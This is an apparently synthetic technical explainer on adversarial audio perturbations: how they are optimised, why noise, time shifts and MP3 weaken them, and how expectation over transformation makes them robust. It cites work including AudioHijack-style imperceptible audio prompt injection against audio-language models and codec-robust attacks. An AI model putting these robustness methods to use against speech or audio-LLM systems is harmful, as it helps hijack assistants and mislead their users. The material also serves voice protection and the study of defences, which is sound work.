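# Making adversarial audio perturbations survive noise, time shifts and compression

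## What an adversarial audio perturbation is and how its effect is measured

An adversarial audio perturbation is a small signal computed and added to a sound recording to change a machine-learning model's output. The recording sounds much the same to a person, but a speech recogniser may transcribe different words, or a voice-cloning program may copy the wrong voice. The original recording is called the carrier, and the carrier plus the perturbation is an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

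Speakers use perturbations to protect their voices from cloning, and attackers use them against speech systems. In both cases, the sound usually changes before it reaches the model. Background noise gets in, the start of the clip shifts, a room adds echo, or a website compresses the file. Many perturbations stop working after such a transformation. One countermeasure is augmentation, which applies random transformations while computing the perturbation. Another is noise smoothing, which averages out abrupt changes in the perturbation.

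### Sound as numbers

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each of which gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. Speech research mostly uses 16,000 (16 kHz), which can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 8 kHz. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an early and influential attack on speech recognition, used 16-bit samples at this rate, so each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A three-second clip has 48,000 samples. A perturbation for that clip is a second list of 48,000 numbers, mostly much smaller, added to the first list entry by entry.

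Engineers compare the strength of sounds in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. Two amplitudes A and B differ by 20·log₁₀(A/B) decibels. A gap of 10 dB is an amplitude ratio of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, and a gap of 15 dB is a ratio of about 5.6. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the same gaps are power ratios of 10 and about 32. A perturbation 15 dB below its carrier still has more than a sixth of the carrier's amplitude, which is much more than a reader might expect of a perturbation described as "imperceptible".

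The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) reveals the frequencies in a recording, which are not directly visible in its samples. It divides the recording into short overlapping frames and computes one complex number for each frequency band in each frame. The number's magnitude (its size) gives the strength of that band, and its phase (its angle) gives the wave's position within its cycle.

The voice-protection method *FreeTalk* (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses frames of 1,024 samples and starts a new one every 512. At 16 kHz, each frame lasts 64 milliseconds, a new one starts every 32, and the frequency bands are about 16 Hz apart. An inverse transform turns this grid of frames and bands back into a waveform, so a designer can compute the perturbation on the grid instead of on the samples and confine it to chosen frequencies.

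### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

Write x for the carrier, δ for the perturbation and f for the model, whose own weights stay fixed throughout. The designer picks a loss L, a single number that falls as the model's output comes closer to the one the designer wants. The task is then:

minimise L(f(x + δ)) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The limit ε keeps the perturbation small. *SceneGuard* (2025), a study of voice protection with background noise, gives about 8/255 as the typical value in earlier protective work. On a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, that is about 3% of the maximum amplitude, or 30 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold. A fixed limit does not change with the loudness of the speech, so if a quiet recording peaks at a tenth of the maximum amplitude, a perturbation at the limit is only 10 dB below the peaks of the voice.

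Designers usually solve the problem by gradient descent, in many small steps. A common form of the step is:

δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each step runs the model on x + δ to compute the loss, then works backwards through the model to find the gradient ∇L. The gradient holds one number per sample, the rate at which the loss would change if that sample increased slightly. The step lowers each sample of δ by a small amount η where the gradient is positive and raises it by η where the gradient is negative. It then clips any value of δ above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. The next step repeats this process from the new δ.

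Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient for sample i. Gradient descent gives each δᵢ the sign that makes its term negative, so all the terms add up. In random noise of the same size, the signs are random and most of the terms cancel. If 48,000 samples all mattered equally, the computed perturbation would move the loss about 220 times (the square root of 48,000) as far as the noise typically does. This is only a rough guide, because real models are not linear and samples do not matter equally. It explains why *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of voice cloning, includes random noise of similar strength as a baseline, since a protection that works no better than random noise has gained nothing from its optimisation.

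There are other ways to keep a perturbation quiet besides a hard limit on every sample. Carlini and Wagner add the perturbation's size to the quantity they minimise, with a constant that sets the weight of quietness relative to success. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, argues that such methods depend heavily on the choice of constant and often need hundreds or thousands of steps to find a balance. Xu's method sets a separate limit for every frequency band in every frame, using a model of masking, in which a strong sound hides a weaker one close to it in pitch or time. After each step, the method cuts the perturbation back to those limits.

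### Protecting a voice and attacking a speech system

Many current voice cloning models need only a few seconds of someone's speech. The model's speaker encoder turns that speech into a speaker embedding, a vector that represents whose voice it is. Another part of the model generates new speech from the embedding and the words the cloner supplies. A protective perturbation is designed to change the embedding. If the encoder places the recording far from the speaker's true voice, the rest of the model may generate speech that sounds like someone else.

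Xu describes the situation with three parties: a speaker who publishes recordings, a cloner who collects them, and a verifier who uses a speaker-verification model to decide whether a voice is genuine. Ideally one would minimise the score that the verifier gives to the cloned speech. That means computing gradients through the whole cloning model, which Xu calls inefficient and, for models that generate speech piece by piece, often infeasible. Protective methods therefore tend to work on the encoder alone. Pu and colleagues take as their loss the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after the change:

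L = E(x) · E(x + δ) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x + δ)‖)

E is the encoder. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so lowering it turns the embedding away from the original voice.

Carlini and Wagner used perturbations to make DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, transcribe recordings as phrases they chose, and they succeeded with every pair of recording and phrase they tried. More recent systems are also vulnerable. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) reports average success rates of 79% to 96% for the AudioHijack method on 13 audio-language models, which feed sound into a large language model. One of the 13, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant, and the method needs the weights of the target model or of a closely related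 one. Microsoft's voice agent was among the commercial targets. According to Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Microsoft replied that the study tested direct interaction with the model and that developers can add further layers of protection.

The two uses differ in who controls the sound after release, which affects the perturbation's survival more than their difference in purpose does. A speaker can't change the perturbation once the recording is published, yet it has to work against software that may not exist yet. The cloner can compress the recording, filter it, try several cloning models and keep the best result. *RVCBench* includes a cloner who treats the perturbation as noise and runs a speech denoiser before cloning.

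An attacker has some advantages. Carlini and Wagner assumed that their file reached the recogniser unchanged, so the attacker controlled the audio right up to the model. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker or uploading it to a video site alters it, but those changes aren't aimed at removing the perturbation. The operator of the speech system may try to remove it by filtering incoming audio, but even then the attacker can discard a failed attempt and try again.

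### One recording or many, a known model or an unknown one

The simplest perturbation is made for a single recording, while a universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that works on many. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) defines a universal perturbation as a pattern whose size stays under a limit and which, when added, changes the model's answer for at least a chosen share of recordings from some source. The paper's patterns succeeded more than 80% of the time against several neural networks that classify sounds.

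In voice protection, "universal" usually has the narrower meaning of one pattern for all of one person's recordings. Pu and colleagues offer both this and a version for single recordings. A universal pattern saves computation because the speaker computes it once and then only has to add it to each recording. But because it must suit every sentence, it can't be tailored to any one of them, and it tends to have to be louder for the same effect.

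A perturbation is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong output and untargeted if any wrong output will do. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks on speech recognition mostly uninteresting, because a misspelt word is of little use to an attacker. For a speaker who wants protection, any wrong voice is enough, and the cosine loss above is untargeted. Xu still steers the embedding towards that of another real speaker, and reports that this gives better sound quality than pushing it away from the original.

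Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. NIST calls everything between the two gray-box. In voice protection, the speaker takes the attacker's role in these definitions.

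Xu takes the encoders from the cloning models used in the tests. This white-box setting is easier than real use, because a speaker seldom knows which model a future cloner will run. Pu and colleagues don't assume this knowledge. They choose a speaker-verification model, compute the perturbation on it, and test the result on other models. This is black-box with respect to the cloner, although the optimisation still has full access to the verification model. They hope the effect will carry over because they suppose that verification and cloning models extract a voice's features in a similar way.

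### Measures of loudness, success and quality

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the carrier with that of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_carrier / P_perturbation)

A higher value means a quieter perturbation. Many papers instead give the perturbation's loudness relative to the carrier in negative decibels, but they do not all compute it the same way. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest single sample of each signal. By that measure, their first set of perturbations averaged −31 dB, with most between −15 and −45 dB. Abdoli and colleagues use the root mean square, which averages over the whole signal.

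A perturbation's level relative to speech can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from peaks or from root mean square (RMS) values. Suppose speech peaks at 10,000 but has an RMS of 1,500, because pauses and soft consonants fill much of the time, and a steady perturbation alternates between 300 and −300. Comparing peaks gives −30 dB, while comparing RMS values gives −14 dB, or an SNR of 14 dB. Decibel figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

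The success rate is the share of trials in which the perturbation had its intended effect. It depends on the criterion for success: Carlini and Wagner accept only an exact transcription of the chosen phrase, while an untargeted test accepts any change in the model's answer.

To measure protection, Pu and colleagues use a mismatch rate (STCMR). They clone a voice from protected recordings, compare the clones with the original speech using a speaker-verification model, and calculate the share that the model does not accept as the same speaker. If it rejects 90 clones out of 100, the rate is 0.90. A high rate is good for the speaker, but the useful measure is how much it exceeds the rate for clones made from the untouched recording. A weak cloning model produces poor likenesses from unprotected speech too, and a strict verifier will reject some of those.

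Word error rate (WER) shows whether the speech is still usable. It is the number of words that a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference text, so one wrong word in twenty gives a WER of 5%. A protective perturbation should keep WER low, whereas an untargeted attack on a recogniser is meant to raise it. Pu and colleagues compare the transcript of the protected recording with that of the original, so mistakes that appear in both do not count.

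Sound quality is usually reported as a mean opinion score (MOS), originally the average of listeners' ratings, normally from 1 to 5. Many studies now predict the ratings with a neural network, as Xu does with NISQA. Pu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 5 but do not specify who or what did the rating. Xu also reports PESQ and STOI, which are computed estimates of perceived speech quality and intelligibility. Predicted scores are easy to obtain and repeatable, but they are only estimates of what people would hear. Any MOS also has to be compared with that of the carrier, the untouched recording, because 3.2 is a serious loss if the carrier scored 4.5 and hardly any loss if it scored 3.4.

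## Why noise, time shifts and compression undo a perturbation

### Noise and the decision boundary

In a linear model, a perturbation would easily survive background noise, because most of the effect of random noise on the model cancels out. White noise, which has the same average strength at every frequency, has only about 1/√L of the effect of a perturbation with the same energy, where L is the number of samples. For a four-second clip at 16 kHz, that is about 1/253, so the noise would typically have to be 48 dB louder than the perturbation (253 times its amplitude) to cancel it. If the perturbation is 30 dB below the speech, such noise is 18 dB above the speech, and nobody could follow the words.

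In 2018, Carlini and Wagner found that their quietest perturbations for DeepSpeech stopped producing the chosen transcript when they added random noise to each sample, even noise too weak to change the correct transcript of ordinary speech. They could make perturbations that withstood such noise, but only by making them louder. Although DeepSpeech is now an old recogniser, the cause of this failure isn't specific to it.

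Noise can undo a perturbation because the search makes the perturbation as quiet as it can. After finding one that works, the method lowers the limit on loudness and searches again, stopping when it can't find a quieter one. This leaves the recording just past the model's decision boundary, the surface between recordings that get different outputs. Nearly all of the perturbation's effect goes into reaching that boundary, so noise only has to undo the small amount beyond it, which is the perturbation's margin.

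Let d be the distance past the boundary and σ the RMS value of the noise. In a linear model, the noise moves the recording towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so the chance of failure is

P = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 3σ, the perturbation fails about once in 740 trials. With d = σ it fails about once in six, and with d = 0 it fails half the time, however quiet the noise is. The original recording is on the other side of the boundary, and for a minimal perturbation its distance is almost the full length of δ. If the noise is as loud as the perturbation, that distance is about 253σ. The same noise therefore leaves ordinary speech alone and ruins half of the perturbed recordings.

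A targeted transcript is even more fragile because the audio must stay on the right side of many decision boundaries at once. DeepSpeech computes character probabilities 50 times a second, and Carlini and Wagner count only an exact transcript as a success. If each of 40 characters independently survived the noise 98% of the time, the whole phrase would survive about 45% of the time.

A refinement of their method shows that a perturbation can have so little margin that a different decoding step breaks it, even when the audio is unchanged. The refinement gives each character its own weight, so that the optimiser pushes none of them further than necessary. This made the perturbations 7 dB quieter on average, but they were reliable only if the recogniser took the most likely character at each step. With a beam search, which compares whole candidate transcripts, the output often came close to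 the chosen phrase without matching it.

The linear calculation also ignores curvature. In a curved loss, noise has a second effect, which on average is

½σ² · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L)

where each c is the loss's curvature in one of L perpendicular directions. At the bottom of a narrow valley all the curvatures are positive, so these terms add up over all L directions (64,000 for the four-second clip) instead of cancelling. Carlini and Wagner did not measure how narrow the region around their perturbations was, but they did show that the loss is far from linear. When they moved away from the original recording along the gradient, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off well before the model produced the chosen phrase.

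The best evidence on margins comes from speaker recognition. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) perturbed 1,000 recordings of ten people so that a recogniser would pick the wrong person. One of their attacks has a confidence setting, which sets how far past the boundary the optimiser goes. At the lowest setting, the recogniser identified the speaker correctly 6.5% of the time. Adding noise removed almost all of the perturbation's effect, raising accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 89.2% on unperturbed recordings with the same noise. At the highest setting, accuracy with added noise was 78.5%. The difference was much larger for MP3 compression at a constant bitrate, where accuracy was 87.6% at the lowest setting and 0.4% at the highest.

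Perturbations with a larger margin were also louder, so these figures alone don't separate the effect of margin from that of loudness. Another comparison in the study does, because its two attacks both ended with an SNR of about 31 dB. One stopped soon after it found a working perturbation, while the other kept optimising for 100 steps. After MP3 compression, the recogniser identified 71.1% of the speakers under the first attack and none under the second. With added noise, it still identified 81.2% under the 100-step attack. A large margin helped greatly against MP3 but only slightly against this noise, which was strong enough to lower accuracy on ordinary speech by ten percentage points.

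### Two kinds of time shift

If someone trims a protected recording or adds silence at its start, the carrier and the perturbation move together, so only the division of the sound into frames changes. If the perturbation comes from a separate source, such as a loudspeaker next to the person talking, it can also move relative to the carrier, which changes how the two waves add up.

In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of shifting the speech and its perturbation together. They made four perturbed recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, added up to 800 samples (0.05 seconds) of silence at the start, and transcribed them with DeepSpeech. The transcripts had matched the chosen phrases exactly before the silence was added, but afterwards they differed by up to 30 single-character edits, in phrases of 22 to 51 characters.

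The perturbation's effect returned when the shift was a multiple of 320 samples. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a shift of exactly that length groups the samples into the same frames, one frame later. A shift of 160 samples gives each frame a mixture of samples from two neighbouring original frames. Dörr and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's perturbations for the recogniser Lingvo, where the effect returned every 512 samples, which is Lingvo's frame step.

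Ordinary speech withstands time shifts because recognisers are trained on recordings in which words begin at any point within a frame. But the perturbation is optimised using only one division of the audio into frames, so it is fitted to that division. Dörr and colleagues call this overfitting.

In practice, nobody can preserve the alignment when the sound travels through the air. At 16 kHz, a sample lasts 62.5 microseconds, in which sound travels 2.1 cm, so moving the microphone a few centimetres can shift the recording by one or two samples. The recogniser also starts listening at an unpredictable moment, which adds a much larger shift.

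A shift of the perturbation relative to the carrier does its damage through phase. Take one frequency component of the perturbation, a·cos(2πft), and suppose that the gradient at that frequency is in step with it. The component's effect on the loss is the average product of the two waves. If the perturbation arrives late by a time τ, that average shrinks by the factor

cos(2πfτ)

At a 16 kHz sampling rate, a one-sample delay leaves a 250 Hz component with 99.5% of its aligned effect and a 4 kHz component with none. At any frequency, a delay of a quarter of a period cancels a component's effect, and a delay of half a period reverses it.

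| Frequency | Factor after 1 sample | Factor after 4 samples | Shortest delay that cancels the effect | Distance in air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 0.995 | 0.924 | 16 samples | 34 cm |
| 1 kHz | 0.924 | 0 | 4 samples | 8.5 cm |
| 2 kHz | 0.707 | −1 | 2 samples | 4.3 cm |
| 4 kHz | 0 | 1 | 1 sample | 2.1 cm |

A delay of one full period restores the effect at a single frequency, as the last row shows, but this helps little when a perturbation has many frequencies, because the effects at different frequencies aren't all restored by the same delay. For a one-sample delay, the factors average zero if the perturbation's effect is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz, and 0.97 if it is confined to frequencies below 1 kHz.

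Many speech models discard the phase of each frequency band and keep only its magnitude, which might seem to make them immune to this problem. But the magnitude of two added sounds depends on their relative phase. If X is the carrier's value in a band, D the perturbation's and φ the angle between them, then

|X + D|² = |X|² + |D|² + 2·|X|·|D|·cos φ

Suppose D is a tenth of X, or 20 dB quieter. It raises the magnitude by 10% when it is in step with the carrier, lowers it by 10% when it is in opposition, and raises it by only 0.5% when it is a quarter of a period out of step. A quiet perturbation therefore works almost entirely through the last term, which a small shift between D and X can remove or reverse. A perturbation that is louder than the carrier in some band, or that falls in a pause, works mainly through |D|², which does not depend on their relative phase.

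Protective noise can work when someone plays it live, even if it isn't exactly aligned with the speech. In a test of *SafeSpeech* (2025), a voice-protection method, a loudspeaker played the computed noise while a laptop recorded the speech. Sending the noise through the devices and networks took 0.369 seconds, or about 5,900 samples at 16 kHz, so it could not be aligned with the speech sample by sample. At 40 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing), the noise still prevented two of three cloning models from copying the voice. At 50 dBA it prevented all three, although people nearby would hear it. It also worked better than random noise, so its effect came from more than loudness. The study attributes this to the method's resistance to augmentation, since re-recording is itself a transformation.

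### How MP3 treats a quiet perturbation

Unlike noise, compression changes a recording in a way that depends on the sound. An MP3 encoder looks for parts of the recording that listeners won't miss and stores them less precisely or leaves them out. Andronic's master's thesis, *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* (2020), describes the three parts of every such encoder.

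An MP3 encoder uses a bank of filters to split the sound into frequency bands. For each band, a model of human hearing estimates the masking threshold, which is the loudest noise that the rest of the sound would hide. The encoder rounds the values in each band to a limited set of levels, spaced so that the rounding error stays below the threshold as far as the permitted file size allows. Speech at 16 kHz with 16-bit samples is 256 kilobits per second (kbps), so an MP3 at 24 kbps has less than a tenth of the original data, and its rounding has to be coarse.

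Suppose that the levels MP3 rounds to in one band are all 10 apart, although its actual levels lie further apart for larger values. A value of 42 becomes 40. If the perturbation adds 2, the value is 44 and still becomes 40, so the perturbation has disappeared. A value of 44 would also become 40, but adding 2 gives 46, which becomes 50, so a change of 2 has turned into a change of 10. Over many values, the erased and enlarged changes roughly balance, leaving a noisy version of the perturbation. Where the speech is weak, every value may round to zero with or without the perturbation, which removes it completely.

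The masking threshold determines how coarsely an encoder can round. Rounding to levels Δ apart gives an RMS error of Δ/√12, so an encoder that lets this error rise to a threshold T can use levels about 3.5·T apart. A perturbation below T is less than 0.29 of that spacing, so at least 70% of values round to the same level as they would without it. Designers who use a masking model to make a perturbation inaudible put it where the codec is least precise. Low-bitrate MP3 also removes high frequencies and leaves gaps in the spectrum, so any perturbation there is lost.

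This reasoning led Andronic to hypothesise that MP3 could defend against hidden perturbations. The reasoning assumes that the codec and the perturbation's designer use the same hearing model, but they may use different ones. At a high bitrate, an encoder can also round more finely than the threshold requires.

### What experiments with compression found

*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020), the published form of this work, tested four recognisers of the same design. One was trained on uncompressed speech, and the other three on MP3s at 128, 64 and 24 kbps respectively. The perturbations came from a single gradient step and only had to cause errors of any kind. The table gives the percentage of characters each recogniser got wrong. The last column is for perturbed speech that had been compressed to MP3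 at 24 kbps.

| Recogniser's training data | Original speech | Perturbed speech | Perturbed speech after MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 17.8 | 62.2 | 57.4 |
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 18.8 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| MP3 at 64 kbps | 18.6 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| MP3 at 24 kbps | 20.2 | 60.5 | 55.3 |

MP3 compression lowered the error rate by about five to seven points, only 11% to 15% of the errors the perturbation had added. Andronic and colleagues' headline figure is a relative reduction of 19% to 21%, but it also includes the effect of converting spectral features back into sound. They had computed the perturbation on those features, and the conversion alone removed about eight points.

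The same team also applied MP3 compression to speech mixed with ordinary noise (white, pink, brown or a babble of voices, at six levels each), and the recognition error rate rose every time. For speech with white noise at an SNR of 10 dB, it rose from 32.7% to 51.2%. MP3 therefore doesn't remove noise in general, and they take the contrast as evidence that it acts specifically on adversarial noise.

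The recogniser in this comparison was trained only on uncompressed speech, so part of the increase comes from giving it MP3s. Compression added more than seven points to the error rate even with very faint brown noise, which barely affected recognition. It must also have added some errors to the perturbed speech, yet the error rate there fell by a net five points. MP3 may therefore have reduced the perturbation's effect by more than five points.

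The study doesn't show whether MP3 removes hidden perturbations, because it tested none, and most of the perturbations it used were louder than the speech. A loud perturbation rises above the masking threshold, and MP3 is designed to preserve sounds above that threshold, so the small reduction is about what we would expect.

In speaker-recognition tests by Chen and colleagues, quieter perturbations were easier to undo, but the outcome again depended on the margin. They also tried variable-bitrate MP3 compression, which hardly affected ordinary speech. It restored 87.4% accuracy against the attack with the smallest margin, but 15.9% against a setting that made the perturbation only about 3 dB louder.

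*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports that lossy compression also weakened its perturbations against audio-language models. It attributes this to compression removing or rounding fine acoustic detail, and predicts that resampling, filtering and added noise would interfere similarly.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbations computed on the waveform, the usual approach, on one open model, Qwen2-Audio, using 50 speech recordings. The success rate was at most 26% after compression with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at most 24% after MP3, and zero after AAC. The perturbations were not especially quiet, and their optimisation had already included Opus compression. The rates for Opus and MP3 hardly changed between 64 and 192 kbps. A higher bitrate should have helped if compression were the only obstacle, so some of the failures probably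 have another cause.

Roh and colleagues compared each perturbation before and after Opus at 16 kbps, by frequency band. The cosine similarity was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz. Squaring these values shows that about 58% of the surviving perturbation's energy still has its original pattern in the low band, and about 9% in the high band. The usual waveform perturbation had almost 30% of its energy above 4 kHz, where a relative shift of one sample is also highly destructive.

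For voice protection, *SceneGuard* states that inaudible perturbations are fragile under MP3, AAC and denoising. This claim supports its own method, which uses audible background noise. Other results are more favourable to quiet perturbations. Xu processed protected recordings in four ways before cloning the voices with FreeVC. Without processing, a speaker-verification model rejected 98.8% of the clones. The rate was 99.6% after rounding to 8 bits and 96.2% after resampling to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz. It was 91.6% after filtering out low and high frequencies, and 91.2% after rebuilding the waveform from a coarse spectrogram.

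Two features of the method probably account for much of this. Xu uses the masking threshold as a limit only where the speech is inaudible. In the audible parts, the method can raise or lower the speech slightly, and a codec has to preserve those parts. The perturbation also only has to produce a wrong voice, not an exact transcript. Some of the rejections may come from the processing itself, since degraded recordings can yield poor clones even without protection. Xu did not test MP3, added noise or a time shift.

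## Optimising a perturbation over random transformations

Ordinary optimisation runs the model on one version of the recording, so the perturbation often works only on that version. One remedy is to run the model on many altered versions and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did this for images in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Speech researchers have since adopted it, sometimes calling it data augmentation.

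### Expectation over transformation

The designer begins by choosing a distribution T of transformations, such as white noise at a random level followed by a random delay. A single draw from T, written t, is one particular transformation. The task is then to minimise the average loss over T:

minimise 𝔼ₜ[L(f(t(x + δ)))] over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The symbol 𝔼ₜ stands for the average over draws of t, in which likelier transformations count for more. T usually contains far too many transformations for anyone to compute this average exactly, but gradient descent only needs an estimate of its gradient. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the separate gradients, so a few random draws give an estimate that is correct on average. Each step goes as follows:

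1. Draw k transformations t₁, …, tₖ at random from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current x + δ, run the model on the k results and compute the k losses.
3. Work backwards through the model and the transformation to find each loss's gradient with respect to δ.
4. Average the k gradients to get g.
5. Update the perturbation, δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(g), −ε, ε), and start again with new draws.

The backward pass is simple for many transformations. If t scales the sound's amplitude by 0.8, the gradient shrinks by the same factor, and if t delays the sound by 100 samples, the gradient moves 100 samples earlier. Compression is harder because its rounding has no usable gradient.

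Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 images with random scaling, rotation, brightness, noise and position. For each image, they chose a wrong label at random as the target and tested the perturbation on 1,000 new draws of the random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label for 96.4% of the draws. They also treated rendering a three-dimensional object as a transformation and optimised the object's surface pattern. Across 200 simulated objects, the average was 83.4%, but some objects did much worse. They 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times, and the rates were 82% and 59%.

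EOT leaves the model alone, which separates it from two procedures with similar names. Data augmentation in the usual sense changes the model's weights w, so that the model gives the right answer y on altered versions of ordinary recordings:

minimise 𝔼[L(f_w(t(x)), y)] over w

Adversarial training also changes the weights. It searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training example and then teaches the model to resist it:

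minimise 𝔼[max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y)] over w

*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) trains an image classifier on perturbations that have to work on several crops of the same image. A speaker protecting a recording can't train the cloning model this way, because it belongs to someone else. Pu and colleagues write that the "data augmentation" in FreeTalk makes the model more robust, but it changes only the perturbation.

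### An example with two frequencies

Suppose a model's score is linear and the designer wants to raise it. One unit of amplitude at 250 Hz raises the score by 1, and one unit at 4 kHz raises it by 2. The perturbation has amplitudes a₁ and a₂ at these frequencies, and its total size √(a₁² + a₂²) must be 1. It arrives 0, 1, 2 or 3 samples late relative to the carrier, with equal probability, at a sampling rate of 16 kHz. A delay of τ seconds multiplies each component's effect by cos(2πfτ), so the score is

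S = a₁ · cos(2π · 250 · τ) + 2a₂ · cos(2π · 4,000 · τ)

If the designer ignores the delay, the best amplitudes are proportional to the sensitivities, with a₁ = 0.447 and a₂ = 0.894, and the score is √5, or about 2.24. A delay of one sample removes the 4 kHz component's contribution, and a delay of two samples reverses it.

To optimise over the four delays, the designer averages each cosine across them. The average is 0.983 at 250 Hz and (1 + 0 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0 at 4 kHz. Amplitude at 4 kHz contributes nothing on average, so the best perturbation puts all its amplitude at 250 Hz.

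| Delay in samples | Score when optimised without delays | Score when optimised over the delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.995 |
| 2 | −1.35 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The second perturbation is much steadier, but without a delay it scores less than half as much as the first because it lacks the frequency to which the model is most sensitive. To match the first perturbation's score of 2.24, it needs 2.24 times the amplitude, an increase of 7 dB.

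The same thing happens with any linear score. Averaging over delays replaces the gradient with an average of its shifted copies, which is a moving average. This leaves slow variations almost unchanged and largely cancels fast ones, so EOT with relative delays makes the perturbation smoother even though the loss has no smoothness term.

A wider range of delays removes the low frequencies too. If the delays are spread evenly over 64 samples, or 4 milliseconds, they cover a full period at 250 Hz and that component also averages to zero. This leaves only the part of the perturbation whose effect doesn't depend on its phase relative to the carrier. Li, Wu and colleagues found such perturbations in *AdvPulse* (2020) by averaging the objective over random delays. They made half-second sounds that work at any point in someone's speech, and report a success rate of about 90% in indoor tests against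 models that recognise speakers or short commands. They also optimised for echo and background noise, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the delays alone.

Noise works differently. In a linear model, its effect averages to zero, so averaging over noise changes nothing. When the loss is curved, the curvature term remains in the average, so EOT favours a broad minimum over a narrow one, even if the narrow one is slightly lower. EOT also pushes the perturbed audio further past the decision boundary, because noisy copies that fall back across it keep the average loss high.

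### FreeTalk's perturbation

FreeTalk computes its perturbation only on the middle frequencies of the STFT. With F frequency bands and a width setting α, the perturbed range runs from F(1 − α)/2 to F(1 + α)/2. Pu and colleagues set α to 0.6, which gives a range of 1.6 to 6.4 kHz at a sampling rate of 16 kHz. They limited the range because they believe cloning systems take a speaker's characteristics mainly from particular bands.

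A mask is meant to restrict the perturbation further, to the stronger parts of the speech, but as printed it excludes almost nothing. It keeps every value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, and that threshold is the smallest magnitude in the range.

The perturbation δ starts as a grid of random complex numbers. If s is the STFT of the carrier, the protected recording is

x̂ = inverse STFT of (s + λ · δ · mask)

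where λ, the noise level, is 0.05 for every recording, loud or quiet.

Each of the 100 optimisation steps first smooths δ over neighbouring frames and builds x̂. It then applies the random augmentations to x̂ and computes the cosine loss from the speaker embedding of the result. The Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that averages recent gradients, changes δ to lower that loss. The printed algorithm makes one augmented copy per step, which is EOT with k = 1, so a whole run uses 100 random draws. The algorithm has no clipping step, so λ sets the perturbation's scale but does not strictly limit it.

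The embeddings come from X-Vector, a speaker-verification model used as a surrogate for the unknown cloning model. X-Vector was trained on speech with added noise and reverberation, so a perturbation that changes its embedding probably has to rely on features of the sound that survive some noise. Part of FreeTalk's robustness may come from this choice of surrogate.

### The three augmentations

The first augmentation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, according to the paper's formula. On a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, speech at a normal recording level has an RMS of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so the SNR is 14 to 20 dB. Listeners would clearly hear the noise but could still follow the words. The paper's text instead gives 0.01 as the variance, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise 0 to 6 dB louder than the speech. The formula is probably correct, since Pu and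 colleagues elsewhere describe the noise as minor.

The second augmentation shifts the sound in time and fills the gap with silence. According to the text, the shift is up to 10% of the clip's length in either direction, or 6,400 samples for a four-second clip. The printed formula instead takes the absolute value of the random number, so every shift is a delay. This hardly matters for frame alignment, because delays alone cover every possible alignment many times over. But delays cut off only the end of the clip, whereas someone who trims a published recording may well cut the beginning.

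FreeTalk shifts the carrier and the perturbation together, whereas the delay in the two-frequency example shifts one relative to the other. FreeTalk's shift therefore does not penalise high frequencies to a comparable degree, and a perturbation between 1.6 and 6.4 kHz can remain effective. The same perturbation would be a poor choice for live playback next to someone talking. X-Vector also averages its features over time to form the embedding, so moving the whole clip by a few frames should change little. Apart from the change of volume, this shift is probably the mildest test of the perturbation.

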